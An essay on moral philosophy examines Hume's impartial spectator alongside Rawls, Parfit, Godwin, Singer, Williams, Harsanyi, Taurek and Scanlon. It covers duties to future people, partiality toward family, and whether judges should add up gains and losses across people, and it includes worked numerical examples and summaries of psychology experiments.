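People born 200 years from now cannot resist us, trade with us or make us feel their resentment. They are as powerless as Hume's imaginary creatures, so by his test we would owe them no justice. Rawls tries to protect them by assuming that the parties to his agreement care about their descendants. Barry thinks this makes duties to future people depend on how much the living happen to care. If the living were indifferent, the only reason not to poison the planet would be that pollution would also hurt future animals, towards whom Rawls recognises duties of compassion.

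Hume's theory allows us to sympathise with people not yet born, even though they have no feelings now, because we can infer what they will feel. The sight of a surgeon's instruments would distress Hume before the first cut because he would infer the pain to come. Similarly, a spectator who sees a factory bury leaking drums of poison can infer that whoever drinks from a nearby well will fall ill. Zagorac points out that humanity, in Hume's sense, requires nothing in return from its objects, and can extend to people in the past and even to characters in plays.

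The date of the illness should then make no difference to how much it counts, for the same reason that we blame a crime in ancient Rome as we would a recent one. A judge may still allow for the chance that the drums will hold. If they have a one in ten chance of leaking, a harm of 100 has an expected size of 10, whether it would happen next year or in two centuries.

A harder problem arises when our choice affects who will exist. The English philosopher Derek Parfit called this the non-identity problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Suppose the people of a valley cut down all its trees to get rich quickly. The money changes where people work and whom they marry, so that after 150 years everyone in the valley is someone who would not otherwise have been born. They suffer from floods and thin soil but are glad to be alive. None of them can complain that the felling made them worse off, because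 without it they would never have lived.

Hume's standard applies more easily to harm to future people than one that requires a particular victim. A spectator judges the character of those who felled the trees, and greed of that kind usually harms whoever comes afterwards, even if the spectator doesn't know who they will be. Hume thinks we can enjoy the thought of a fertile but empty country because some passions of the imagination are "independent of the real existence of their objects".

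But to condemn the felling in this case, the spectator must compare the flooded inhabitants with the happier people who would have lived there instead, and so sympathise with people who will never exist. If their lost happiness counts against the felling, then the lost happiness of everyone who might have filled an empty country seems to count against leaving it empty. Hume is pleased by the thought of those inhabitants, but he does not suggest that anyone has a duty to produce them.

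Hume's argument for the common point of view also helps less with future people. It relies on interests that look the same to every spectator, but spectators who agree about every living person can still imagine different populations for the valley. Sen finds a similar difficulty in closed impartiality, which lets only the members of a society choose its principles. If the principles affect who is born, nobody can say who the members are until they have chosen the principles.

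## Can an impartial judge approve of favouring one's own family and friends?

Hume's judge does not blame a mother who pays for her son's violin lessons when she could have bought medicine for a stranger's child. It may seem that an impartial judge should blame her if similar interests count equally, whoever has them, but a judge can be impartial without requiring the mother to be impartial too.

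### The judge and the person judged

People can be impartial in judging a trait or in choosing how to act. An impartial judge gives equal weight to everyone a trait affects when deciding whether it is a virtue, while a person who chooses impartially gives everyone equal weight in every action. Hume asks spectators to judge impartially, but he does not ask the people they judge to choose impartially. His instruction to ignore whether those affected are acquaintances or strangers is meant for people judging a mother who favours her own child, not for the mother herself.

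Hume's impartial judge expects people to favour those close to them. In *Justice, whether a natural or artificial virtue?*, Hume observes that a man naturally loves his children most, then his nephews, then his cousins, and strangers least. He thinks our ordinary ideas of duty follow the same order. We judge people's passions by their usual strength in human beings, just as we judge an animal's limbs by the proportions usual in its species. We blame a father who neglects his child because the neglect shows that he lacks an affection parents normally have.

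We also blame people for too much partiality. In *Of the origin of justice and property*, Hume says we disapprove of a man who "centers all his affections in his family", and of one who puts a stranger before his family when their interests conflict. But this remark comes from his discussion of the "uncultivated" morality that merely reinforces people's partiality. So perhaps our approval of partial parents is a first reaction that the common point of view should correct.

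In a note in the *Enquiry*, Hume says that nature has "wisely ordained" that private ties should usually outweigh universal concerns, because people need a "proper limited object" if their feelings and efforts are to achieve anything. He adds that we feel livelier approval for a small benefit to a friend than for a great benefit to a distant country, and that we correct for this by reflection. So he thinks it is good that people mostly act on private ties, but that judges should correct for the effect of their own ties on their feelings.

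Hume's reason is that attention does more good when people don't spread it too thinly. Suppose that an hour of a parent's care does 3 units of good for her own child, whom she knows well, and 1 unit for a child she hardly knows. Ten parents who each spend an hour on their own child do 30 units of good, but they do only 12 if each divides the hour equally among all ten children. A judge who gives every child equal weight will therefore prefer the partial parents. But an eleventh child with no parents would get nothing from them.

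### Godwin's fire

The English political philosopher William Godwin thought that people should also be impartial in what they do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William Godwin* describes his best-known example, in which two people are in a burning room and I can save only one. They are Archbishop Fénelon, who is about to write *Télémaque*, a celebrated story attacking the French monarchy, and a chambermaid, who is my mother. In *Enquiry Concerning Political Justice* (1793), Godwin answers that I should save Fénelon because his life is worth more to mankind, and that it makes no difference that the chambermaid is my mother.

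Suppose a daughter can save either Fénelon or her mother from a fire, and that saving Fénelon would do 100 units of good while saving her mother would do 10. If she chose impartially, she would save Fénelon, but an impartial judge of her character would also consider the rest of her life. If her devotion does her mother one unit of good each week, it does 1,040 units over twenty years. Even if the fire were certain to happen, her devotion would result in 90 fewer units of good on that one occasion. The judge can therefore approve of the devotion that leads her to save her mother, even though saving Fénelon would have done more good.

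This assumes that she could not have been devoted to her mother for twenty years and still have left her in the fire. If she could have done both, the most useful character would be a devoted one that made an exception for great benefactors, and the two levels would give the same answer. Hume has some reason to doubt that people can love like that. In *Some farther Considerations with regard to Justice*, he describes a parent who "flies to the relief of his child", with no time to think about what anyone else would do. A daughter who could stop to compare her mother's value with an archbishop's would probably have been less devoted before the fire.

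Godwin could reply that this explains why we admire the daughter but doesn't show that she did the right thing. But Hume doesn't judge acts separately from their motives. He thinks "the external performance has no merit", so he would ask what motive the rescue revealed. He can also say that the daughter had a duty to save her mother, since he thinks duties depend on how strong people's affections usually are. Godwin would be unlikely to accept this, because he denies that the usual strength of an affection has any authority.

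According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William Godwin (1756–1836)*, Godwin later counted his neglect of feeling and the private affections among the errors of his first edition. Gough Thomas's *William Godwin* (2019) explains that the second edition already made two concessions. The first was that finding the morally correct answer is much harder than Godwin had suggested. A rescuer in a burning room, for example, can hardly be sure what an unwritten book will do for mankind. The second was that reasoning cannot move us to act unless we also care about the outcome, which is close to Hume's argument against the rationalists.

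### Distance and the duty to aid

Peter Singer does not need an archbishop to argue that strangers have strong claims on us. In "Famine, Affluence, and Morality" (1972), he wrote about refugees from East Bengal who were dying for lack of food, shelter and medicine. His argument has three steps:

1. Suffering and death from such causes are bad.
2. If we can prevent something bad without giving up anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it.
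3. We can prevent some of this suffering by giving money to relief organisations, so we ought to give until giving more would cost us something of comparable importance.

Singer supports the second step with the example of a child drowning in a shallow pond. A passer-by should rescue the child, even though it will ruin their clothes. The principle does not mention distance, so he thinks a child thousands of miles away has as strong a claim to our help as one a few yards away. He also offers a weaker principle, under which we need to give up only things that have no moral importance. Even this principle would require most well-off people to give far more than they do.

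Hume agrees that a death abroad is as bad as one nearby. He also says that a rich man has a "moral obligation" to give people in need a share of what he can spare. But he measures blame by the usual strength of people's affections, so a man who gives nothing to refugees abroad may escape blame if he cares about them as much as most people do. Singer can object that, by this measure, nobody could criticise a failing that everyone shares. The objection is serious because weak concern for distant strangers is so common that Hume treats it as part of human nature.

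Hume's argument that attention does more good close to home is also weaker for money than for care. A parent may comfort her son far better than a stranger could, but the money she spends on his violin lessons might save another child's life. Singer adds that fast communications and relief organisations have made it much easier to help people far away. In Hume's day, someone in Edinburgh could do very little about a famine in Bengal.

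In *One World* (2002), Singer accepts on impartial grounds that parents love their own children more than other children, since children need that love and attempts to raise them communally have not replaced it. He and Hume both assess parental love by its effects, but Singer would limit much more strictly what parents may spend on their own children while others are starving.

### One thought too many

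The English philosopher Bernard Williams objected to asking for an impartial justification at all. In "Persons, Character and Morality" (1976), he discusses a man who can save only one of two people in equal danger, one of whom is his wife. A philosopher might defend the man by saying that it is permissible to save one's wife in such situations. Williams replies that if this is part of what moves the man, he has "one thought too many". His wife might have hoped he would save her simply because she was his wife. Williams thinks that without deep attachments people would have little reason to go on living, so morality cannot demand that they always put impartiality first.

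Hume agrees that the husband should act from love. He argues that an action gets its merit from a virtuous motive. If that motive were a wish to do something virtuous, the action would have to be virtuous before anyone could have the motive. So some other motive, such as love, must come first. Hume allows that a man who lacks the usual feeling may "hate himself upon that account" and do the same thing from duty, but he thinks such a man is trying to acquire the feeling or to hide from himself that he lacks it.

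Unlike Williams, Hume lets spectators judge the love itself. They may approve of the husband's love even if he never thought about their approval, and disapprove when love goes too far. Williams is right that a good husband needn't consult an impartial judge before he jumps into the water. But love also leads people to lie to the police for their husbands, and someone has to be able to judge when that is wrong.

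In "Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality" (1984), the American philosopher Peter Railton tries to reconcile love with consequentialism, the view that we should bring about the best results overall. He imagines a couple, Juan and Linda, who live in different cities. Linda is feeling low, so Juan pays to visit her, although the money might have done more good if given to charity. Railton argues that a consequentialist can be someone like Juan, because people who love and can rely on each other may do more good over their lives than people who are ready to drop their commitments whenever they calculate that doing so would do more good. Juan need not think about this when he buys the ticket, but he would try to change his way of life if he came to believe it did more harm than good. Railton allows that the trip itself might still be wrong, even if Juan has the best character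 he could have.

Railton's view is close to Hume's view that we should judge a character by its usual effects. But Railton asks which character would do the most good, while Hume asks only for affections of the usual strength. Hume also thinks we admire some kinds of love for more than their results. He says that nothing touches a humane person more than someone who attends to a friend's smallest concerns, even though such attentions have "little influence on society".

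Railton's defence faces another objection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Special Obligations* explains that critics of consequentialism often appeal to duties we owe only to certain people, such as friends and relatives. These duties depend on who the agent is. If Juan could get two other husbands to visit their lonely wives by ignoring Linda, a consequentialist would have a reason to recommend ignoring her. Most people would say that Juan owes Linda the visit, however many other wives receive one. Railton can reply that a loving husband would not treat her that way, and that it is good for people to be loving husbands. But then the value of such love in general, rather than anything Juan owes to Linda, still ultimately justifies the visit.

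### Helping a stranger instead of a relative

The psychologists McManus, Kleiman-Weiner and Young (2020), in *What We Owe to Family*, tested whether people think worse of those who put strangers before relatives. In five studies, participants read about people who helped or neglected strangers and relatives, then rated how moral and trustworthy those people were.

| What the people in the story did | Whom participants rated more favourably |
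|---|---|
| One helped a stranger, another helped a relative | The one who helped the stranger |
| Each could help only one, and chose differently | The one who chose the relative |
| One neglected a stranger, another neglected a relative | The one who neglected the stranger |
| They chose differently in a role that required impartiality | The one who chose the stranger |

The first two rows match Hume closely. He says that no character can be more amiable than a man who extends his generosity "even to the greatest strangers", but also that we blame someone who puts a stranger before his family. McManus and colleagues explain their results by what participants thought people owed their relatives. Helping a stranger seems especially good because we don't usually owe strangers help, but it doesn't excuse failing to help someone we do owe it to.

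In "The Costs of Being Consequentialist" (2018), Jim Everett, Nadira Faber, Julian Savulescu and Molly Crockett compared reactions to people who favoured their own relatives and people who did whatever helped most, whoever benefited. Across four studies with 2,086 participants, they found that participants preferred the partial person as a friend or spouse, but not as a political leader.

This pattern resembles Hume's test, in which I judge somebody by whether I could wish to stand in every relation of life to them. A wife gains from a husband who puts her first, but a citizen has nothing to gain from a minister who puts his own wife first. However, the participants may have been thinking only of their own gain, which the common point of view excludes. The ratings that McManus and colleagues collected are better evidence of impartial approval, because their participants had no stake in whether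 a stranger in a story helped his cousin.

### When loyalty becomes nepotism

The last row of the table concerns people whose role requires them to be impartial. A baker may hire her daughter in her own shop, but a headmistress who gives her daughter a parish-funded post over a better teacher is guilty of nepotism, even though both women may love their daughters equally. The philosopher Charles Fried, whose example of the drowning wife Williams borrowed, made a similar distinction, suggesting that a ship's captain might have to ignore personal ties that a private rescuer could act on.

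Hume's account of justice explains much of this difference. In *Some farther reflections concerning justice and injustice*, he imagines two men who both claim an estate. One is my enemy, a rich and foolish bachelor, and the other is my friend, a poor and sensible man with a large family. Friendship, pity and the public good all favour my friend, and Hume says that without rules of property it would be perfectly moral to help him get the estate. But possessions are safe only under fixed rules that ignore these reasons, and such rules may give the estate to the bachelor.

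For the same reason, Hume thinks nothing could be more dangerous than letting judges consider "private friendship or enmity" even in the smallest case. He adds that people who believe they lost only through favouritism feel the strongest ill will towards the judge. The headmistress is in much the same position as a judge, because she has undertaken to choose teachers for the school and the salary is not hers to give away. The corrupt customs officer also provided for his nephew with other people's money.

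But if the rules themselves permit favouritism, Hume's account gives us no reason to call it unjust. Ministers in Hume's Britain commonly gave public posts to relatives and friends. Someone who wanted to condemn them would first have to argue for a rule against it, on the ground that bad appointments harm the public. Rules of property can also protect a great deal of partiality. They let a landowner leave his foolish son a fortune, although the headmistress may not give her daughter even a modest salary from parish funds. Hume defends inheritance partly because people work harder when they can leave their wealth to their children, though he admits that a bad man may use what he inherits to do harm.

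Hume also excuses a statesman who puts his own country first. In another note to the *Enquiry*, he says that we "never expect any regard to distant nations" when countries compete, and that mankind does better when everyone looks after their own community. But an experiment run during the COVID-19 pandemic suggests that people do value such regard in a leader. Everett and colleagues (2021) found that 23,929 participants in 22 countries put more trust in leaders who wanted to send scarce medical supplies wherever they would do most good than in leaders who wanted to keep them for their own citizens.

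## Should an impartial judge add up gains and losses across people?

A leader who wants to send medical supplies wherever they will do the most good has to compare what different people would gain and lose. The spectators who judged the strict joiner had to do the same. Those who counted both apprentices equally subtracted Ben's loss of 4 from Ann's gain of 6 and approved, as if her gain made up for his misery. Philosophers call combining people's gains and losses in this way aggregation. A judge can be impartial without aggregating. One who considered only how the worst-off person fares would disapprove of the joiner's strictness, whether that person was Ann or Ben.

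### One spectator living many lives

People often add up gains and losses within their own lives. Someone who visits the dentist accepts some pain now to avoid a worse toothache later. In *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971, Rawls (1999) argues that utilitarians extend this way of thinking from one life to a whole society. The classical utilitarianism he criticises holds that a society is just when its institutions produce the greatest total satisfaction among its members.

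The idea of a sympathetic spectator makes this extension seem natural. The spectator imagines being in each person's place in turn and feels that person's pleasures and pains. Pains cancel pleasures, and the strength of the spectator's final approval matches the balance across everyone. If we take this approval as our standard, we will choose whatever produces the greatest total, as a prudent person would if they were going to live all those lives one after another.

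But nobody lives all those lives. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart, whom Rawls quotes, asks why I may choose a painful visit to the dentist to spare myself a toothache, but may not choose similar pain for Jones to spare Robinson a toothache. The obvious answer is that I benefit from my own pain, whereas Jones gets only the pain. Rawls concludes that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons".

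If a larger gain to some people can always make up for a smaller loss to others, it could justify taking away a few people's liberty for the benefit of many. Utilitarians reply that in practice doing so would hardly ever produce the greatest total. Rawls thinks this reply makes liberty depend on uncertain calculations.

Utilitarians also count every satisfaction, whatever its source. They would count the annoyance of the townspeople who resented the joiner's fairness to a boy from a despised family, and if there were enough of these people, their annoyance would outweigh the boy's gain. Rawls holds that pleasure in other people's lesser liberty has no value, because it requires breaking principles that everyone would accept in a fair agreement. If he is right, spectators have a reason to ignore the town's annoyance, but they could not find that reason just by looking at who gained and who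 lost.

Utilitarians can defend adding gains and losses without imagining that one person lives every life. They can say that Ann and Ben are separate people whose welfare matters equally, so a larger gain to one matters more than a smaller loss to the other. Rawls accepts that extending reasoning about one life to many lives is the most natural way to arrive at utilitarianism, but not the only way. But utilitarians who take this approach still have to explain why Ben should accept a loss and get nothing in return.

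### Does the objection reach Hume?

Rawls borrows Hume's psychology to describe the sympathetic spectator, but he denies that Hume was strictly a utilitarian. He thinks Hume uses "utility" to mean the general interests and necessities of society. Rawls reads Hume as assuming that everyone gains from law and government in the long run, and as never mentioning that some people's gains might outweigh other people's losses.

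Hume's remark that the whole scheme of justice is advantageous "to the society and to every individual" supports this reading. The widow who must pay duty on her wine loses money that day but gains from living under settled rules. The loss and the gain are both hers, so the separateness of persons raises no difficulty. But it is doubtful that every individual gains. A slave who can own nothing may lose from the rules of property all his life, and Hume does not say how much benefit to others would justify those rules.

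Hume also judges characters rather than distributions of benefits. A spectator can disapprove of a minister's callousness without working out whether his policies raised or lowered the country's total happiness. But this only partly avoids the problem, because the joiner's strictness is a character trait that helps Ann and harms Ben. A spectator who wants an overall verdict must combine the two effects somehow.

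In Book 2 of the *Treatise*, Hume describes how opposite feelings combine, though he is not discussing moral judgement there. A man who loses a lawsuit on the day his son is born feels grief and joy by turns, and neither softens the other much. When a single event is partly good and partly bad, the two feelings can cancel out, like an acid and an alkali. So a spectator who thinks about Ann and then about Ben may feel pleased and sorry by turns, while one who thinks about the strictness that affected them both may have a single, weaker feeling.

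The weaker feeling is closer to a sum, but it would depend on how vividly the spectator pictured each apprentice. Such a feeling can be far from a sum, as it is for admirers of military heroes, who find one hero easier to picture than thousands of victims. A judge ought to correct for that. Hume never says that judges should add up gains and losses, though this is an obvious next step once they have given each person's gains and losses equal weight.

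Hume's test of whether I could wish to stand in every relation of life to someone suggests considering each position separately instead of adding up gains and losses. By this test, the joiner falls short of a perfect character because nobody would wish to be in Ben's place, however well Ann does. But the test does not settle whether the joiner's strictness is a virtue or a vice on the whole. Rawls's objection therefore applies to a rule that Hume did not adopt, though Hume offers no clear alternative for traits that help some people and harm others.

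### Harsanyi's two results

The economist John Harsanyi tried to justify adding up gains and losses across people by starting from how rational people choose between gambles. He used a method for measuring preferences developed by the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern.

Suppose Ann would most like to be a joiner and least like to be a kitchen maid, with weaving in between. We give joinery a utility of 1 and kitchen work a utility of 0. If she is indifferent between becoming a weaver for certain and a gamble with a 70 per cent chance of joinery and a 30 per cent chance of kitchen work, weaving has a utility of 0.7. If her preferences meet certain consistency conditions, she always prefers the gamble with the highest expected utility, which we find by multiplying the utility of each outcome by its probability and adding up the results.

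In Harsanyi's Impartial Observer Theorem, an observer imagines having an equal chance of becoming each of *n* people. He makes three assumptions:

1. The observer's preferences between such gambles meet the conditions of consistency.
2. When the observer imagines being a particular person, they adopt that person's tastes as well as their circumstances.
3. The observer can compare different people's utilities on a single scale.

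The chance of being any one person is 1/*n*. If *U*ᵢ is the utility of person *i*, the observer therefore ranks outcomes by

*W* = (1/*n*)Σ*U*ᵢ

This is the average utility. If the population is fixed, the outcome with the highest average also has the highest total, but if the population varies, the two outcomes can differ. Three people with a utility of 7 each have a higher average than four people with 6 each, but a lower total, 21 against 24. Rawls observes that a self-interested chooser with no aversion to risk would maximise the average, while perfect altruists would maximise the total, because they would want as much happiness as possible to sympathise with.

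Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem does not require anyone to imagine being somebody else. Mongin (1994) quotes his claim that it relies "merely on Pareto-optimality and on the Bayesian rationality postulates". It assumes that:

1. Each person's preferences between gambles meet the conditions of consistency.
2. The overall ranking, which an impartial judge might make, meets them too.
3. If everyone is indifferent between two options, the judge is also indifferent between them.

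It follows that the judge must rank options by a weighted sum of people's utilities:

*W* = Σ*a*ᵢ*U*ᵢ

Here *a*ᵢ is the weight that the judge gives to person *i*. If the judge must also prefer any option that is better for someone and worse for nobody, all the weights must be positive, but they need not be equal. A judge could count Ann five times as much as Ben and still meet the theorem's conditions, so equal weights require a separate argument.

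A coin toss shows why the judge has to add utilities. Suppose option X gives Ann a utility of 1 and Ben 0, option Y gives Ann 0 and Ben 1, and option Z gives each of them 0.5. A fair toss between X and Y gives each an expected utility of 0.5, so both are indifferent between the toss and Z. By the third assumption, the judge is indifferent too. By the second, the judge must value the toss halfway between X and Y. The judge must therefore value Z halfway between them as well, and cannot value it more for being equal.

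The American economist Peter Diamond objected to the second assumption in 1967. Suppose Ann and Ben both need a medicine, there is only one dose, and the judge thinks it equally good for either to get it. According to the second assumption, tossing a coin is no better than giving the dose to Ann. Diamond thought the toss was better because it gives Ben a fair chance. One could reply that if Ben cares about having a fair chance, we should include this in his utility. But the toss might be fairer even if Ben cared only about getting the medicine.

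### Do these utilities measure welfare?

The utilities in Harsanyi's theorems represent how people choose between gambles. Amartya Sen and the economist John Weymark object that these numbers need not measure how well people's lives go. On their view, as Greaves explains in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Harsanyi may have shown that overall good is a sum of such utilities, but this is utilitarianism only if the utilities measure well-being.

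Suppose that Ann and Ben are both cautious, so that each one's utility is the square root of their welfare.

| | Ann's welfare | Ben's welfare | Total welfare | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal outcome | 100 | 0 | 100 | 10 |
| Equal outcome | 36 | 36 | 72 | 12 |

A judge who adds up utilities will choose the equal outcome, while a utilitarian who wants the greatest total welfare will choose the unequal one. Harsanyi's formula is still mathematically correct, but the judge who follows it is not maximising welfare.

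Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, puts the objection in terms of measurement. He and Sen had argued that von Neumann–Morgenstern theory is ordinal, meaning that it represents only how someone ranks the options. Replacing every gamble's expected utility with its cube, for instance, would leave Ann's ranking the same. Utilitarianism needs cardinal utilities, which also measure how much better one option is than another.

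Greaves replies that "well-being" has no precise quantitative meaning of its own against which we could check the utilities. We may know that Ann would be better off as a weaver than as a kitchen maid, but ordinary usage doesn't settle whether that improvement is seven-tenths as large as the one from kitchen maid to joiner. If nothing else fixes the sizes of these differences, Harsanyi is free to measure them by choices between gambles.

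The dispute therefore depends on whether people can compare amounts of welfare without thinking about gambles. They sometimes seem able to. Ben might feel that his first month of dread was much worse than his second, and this feeling has no obvious connection with the risks he would take to avoid either. Hume's spectator also sympathises with pleasures and pains rather than with attitudes to risk, so a measure of how people feel seems more appropriate for him.

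Weymark grants that the philosophers John Broome and Mathias Risse have identified a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen overlooked, but he does not think their proposal rescues Harsanyi's argument. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) try to answer Sen by adding assumptions to the Aggregation Theorem to make its conclusion utilitarian. In doing so, they concede that Harsanyi's own assumptions need supplementing.

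### Behind the veil of ignorance

Rawls also asks what basic principles people would choose for their society if they did not know who they were. A "veil of ignorance" hides their wealth, talents, social position, and religious and moral convictions. They want to advance their own interests, but they cannot tailor the principles to benefit themselves. A rich man might oppose a tax for poor relief, and a poor man might support it, but neither can argue from his own position if he doesn't know what it is.

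Rawls thinks they would choose two principles. The first, which takes priority, guarantees everyone the same basic liberties. The second permits social and economic inequalities only if everyone has a fair opportunity to reach the better positions and the inequalities benefit the least advantaged as much as possible. This last condition is called the difference principle. Suppose two policies respect everyone's liberties and differ only in what three people get.

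| | First person | Second person | Third person | Total | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 10 | 10 | 1 | 21 | 7 | 1 |
| Policy B | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 | 6 | 6 |

If the numbers are utilities, Harsanyi's observer, who has a one in three chance of being each person, expects 7 from A and 6 from B, and so chooses A. Rawls's concern for the worst off favours B, because the worst-off person gets 6 in B and only 1 in A.

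Rawls gives the people behind his veil less information than Harsanyi gives his observer. They know so little about their society that they have no grounds for assigning odds, equal or otherwise. They also know they may have interests, such as practising a religion, that they could not responsibly gamble with. Rawls adds that an agreement is binding, so they cannot in good faith accept a principle if they might be unable to live with the result. Someone who chose A, turned out to be the third person and then tried to overturn the policy would not have made a real agreement.

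*Cultural theory and political philosophy* attributes Rawls's conclusion to pessimism and to a dislike of risk and of unknown odds. Harsanyi thought so much caution was irrational. In a 1975 reply to Rawls, he imagines someone in New York who can take a dull, badly paid job there or fly to Chicago for an excellent one. If she always chose the option with the least bad worst outcome, she would stay in New York because the plane might crash. Rawls can answer that he never recommended this rule for everyday decisions. She knows crashes are very rare, whereas people behind the veil don't know the odds and are choosing for their whole lives.

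How much the two men disagree also depends on what the numbers in the table measure. If they measure income, and everyone's utility is the square root of their income, the average utility is about 2.44 under A and 2.45 under B. Harsanyi's observer would then narrowly choose B without giving priority to the worst off. If the numbers are utilities, they already reflect people's caution about risk, so the observer has no reason to allow for it again. The difference principle applies to goods such as income and opportunities, not to satisfaction.

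A judge could also give extra weight to people who are worse off without ignoring everyone else. Derek Parfit called this the priority view. A judge who valued each person's welfare at its square root would narrowly prefer B in the table. But if A gave the first two people 12 each, the judge would prefer A, because its square roots would add up to about 7.93, compared with 7.35 for B. A judge who shared Rawls's concern for the worst off would still prefer B.

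Rawls models impartiality on people who are ignorant and self-interested rather than on a spectator who knows everything and loves everyone. He defends this choice by arguing that love does not settle what to do when the people we love have conflicting claims. A mother who loves her two sons equally may still not know which of them to send to school if she can afford only one place. Loving them more would not give her the principle she needs for dividing benefits between them.

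Following the philosopher Thomas Nagel, Rawls also considers someone who knows that they will split into all the members of a society and then live each life separately. If I were to become all three people in the table, I would face no risk, because I would certainly live all three lives. But my third future self would get 1 and never enjoy what the other two had. Rawls admits that it is unclear what I would choose, but he thinks the greatest total no longer seems the natural choice.

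### What people choose when they don't know who they will be

In *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning favors the greater good*, the psychologists Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019) tested simple versions of the veil in seven experiments with 6,261 participants. In one, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless somebody pushes a sixth person off a footbridge into its path. Participants in the veil group first imagined having an equal chance of being any of the six, so that pushing would give them a five in six chance of living and not pushing a one in six chance. They said what they would selfishly want the decision-maker to do, then judged the ordinary version of the case. A control group judged only the ordinary version.

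The participants who had reasoned behind the veil were more likely to approve of pushing. Huang and colleagues found similar effects for a medical dilemma, self-driving cars, and a real choice between a more and a less effective charity. In an experiment with 735 people, they tested whether thinking about probabilities was enough to produce the effect. A car could save nine pedestrians by swerving and killing its passenger. Some participants imagined a one in ten chance of being the passenger, which gave them an equal chance of being any of the ten people, while others imagined a nine in ten chance. Those given the equal chance were more likely to approve of swerving.

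A later study used the same method during the COVID-19 pandemic. In Huang, Bernhard and colleagues' *Veil-of-Ignorance Reasoning Mitigates Self-Serving Bias* (2021), a hospital can give its last ventilator either to a 65-year-old who arrived first or to a 25-year-old who arrived moments later, and whoever gets it will live to 80. In two experiments, with 414 and 1,276 participants, people who first imagined an equal chance of being either patient became more willing to save the younger one. The exercise reversed older participants' opposition to favouring the young.

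This is good evidence that imagining other positions can weaken self-interest. In *Redirecting Rawlsian Reasoning Toward the Greater Good*, Greene, Huang and Bazerman also argue that their findings support consequentialist ethics. But they asked participants to imagine an equal chance of being each person affected, as Harsanyi does, whereas Rawls assumes that the odds are unknown. Given equal odds, anyone who wants to survive will favour saving the larger number. The experiments do not show that we should settle moral questions by imagining equal odds.

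In experiments reported in *Choosing Justice* (1992), Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer put students in groups of five and taught them four principles for sharing income: maximize the lowest income, maximize the average, maximize the average while guaranteeing a minimum income, or maximize the average while limiting the gap between rich and poor. Each group discussed the principles and tried to agree unanimously on one. The experimenters then applied the group's principle, assigned its members to incomes at random and paid them accordingly.

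Nearly four-fifths of the groups chose the highest average income with a floor under the lowest. About an eighth chose the highest average with no floor, and hardly any chose to make the lowest income as high as possible. Suppose a third policy, C, gives the three people in the table 9, 8 and 3. Under the most popular rule, with the floor set at 3, a group would reject A because someone gets only 1, and choose C over B because its total is 20 rather than 18.

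These results count against Rawls's prediction about what people would choose, though the students were dividing modest payments, not lifetime prospects. They also count against a purely utilitarian reading, since most groups gave up some of the average to protect the worst off. Rawls considers a similar mixture in his book and objects that it leaves open how high the minimum should be. People might set it by asking what the worst off need, and so rely on something like his own principle without admitting it.

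### Should the numbers count?

Some philosophers object to adding even when every person stands to lose the same thing. In "Should the Numbers Count?" (1977), the American philosopher John Taurek imagines six people who will die without a drug. One needs the whole supply, while the other five need a fifth each. Most people would save the five. Taurek would toss a coin to give everyone an equal chance.

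John Taurek imagines a drug that could save either one person who needs all of it or five people who each need a fifth. He argues that each of the five would lose only what the one would lose, their own life, so none of them has a stronger claim to the drug than the one does. He would save five valuable paintings from a fire rather than one, because he cares about paintings for their value, but he wants to save people because of what death would mean to each of them.

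Few people accept this. *The Intensive Care Lifeboat*, a survey of public attitudes to rationing intensive care for newborn babies, asked respondents whether to send a lifeboat to five people or to one, and the overwhelming majority chose the five. Philosophers who favour tossing a coin admit that their view is counterintuitive, so the survey does not refute them.

Taurek's view faces a more serious difficulty when we add people one at a time. If one person is on each of two rocks and we can reach only one rock, tossing a coin seems fair. But if we then notice a second person on one of the rocks and still toss the coin, we do exactly what we would have done had that person not been there. They can complain, on their own behalf and without adding their loss to anybody else's, that we have given their life no weight. Taurek can reply that they count because they too have a half chance of rescue.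 But by the same reasoning, we should toss a coin between saving one person and saving a million.

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon holds that an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that permitted it. Each objection has to come from a single person's point of view, so people cannot combine small complaints into a large one. Scanlon therefore uses the complaint of the additional person in the larger group to explain why we should save the larger number.

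Scanlon illustrates this with Jones, who has had an accident in the transmitter room of a television station. Heavy equipment has crushed his hand and is giving him extremely painful electric shocks. To free him, we would have to interrupt a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. If we wait an hour until the match is over, his injury will get no worse, but he will be in agony throughout. Suppose his agony is a harm of 1,000 and each viewer's loss is 0.01. With a million viewers, the total loss would be 10,000, so a judge who added up the harms would leave him there until the match ended. Scanlon would rescue him at once, however many people were watching, because no viewer has a complaint comparable to his.

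Comparing people one by one creates a difficulty because it also rules out combining serious harms. If we can either save one person's life or prevent a thousand others from becoming paralysed, this method favours saving the one, since no one in the larger group stands to lose as much. Scanlon's argument about the additional person does not help, because it depends on a tie between the individual claims. He therefore considers allowing people to combine harms that are nearly as serious as the one on the other side.

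The philosopher Alex Voorhoeve developed this idea in "How Should We Aggregate Competing Claims?" (2014). On his view, called limited aggregation, we add up claims only if they are relevant, meaning strong enough compared with the strongest competing claim. He explains relevance by what a person may do for their own sake. I might be allowed to save my own legs rather than a stranger's life, but I would not be allowed to let a stranger die to avoid a headache. Saving the legs of many people can therefore outweigh saving one life, but preventing headaches cannot, however many people would have them.

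But this makes choices depend on which other options are available. Suppose a claim is relevant only if it is at least a tenth as strong as the strongest competing claim, and a hospital can help only one of three groups.

| Group | Strength of each claim | Combined strength |
|---|---|---|
| 1 person who will die | 100 | 100 |
| 10 people who will each lose a hand | 20 | 200 |
| 100 people with sprained wrists | 3 | 300 |

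If the hospital has to choose between the dying person and the hands, it should save the hands, by 200 to 100. If it has to choose between the hands and the sprains, it should treat the sprains, by 300 to 200. But if it has to choose between the dying person and the sprains, it should save the dying person, because a sprain is too minor to be relevant to a death.

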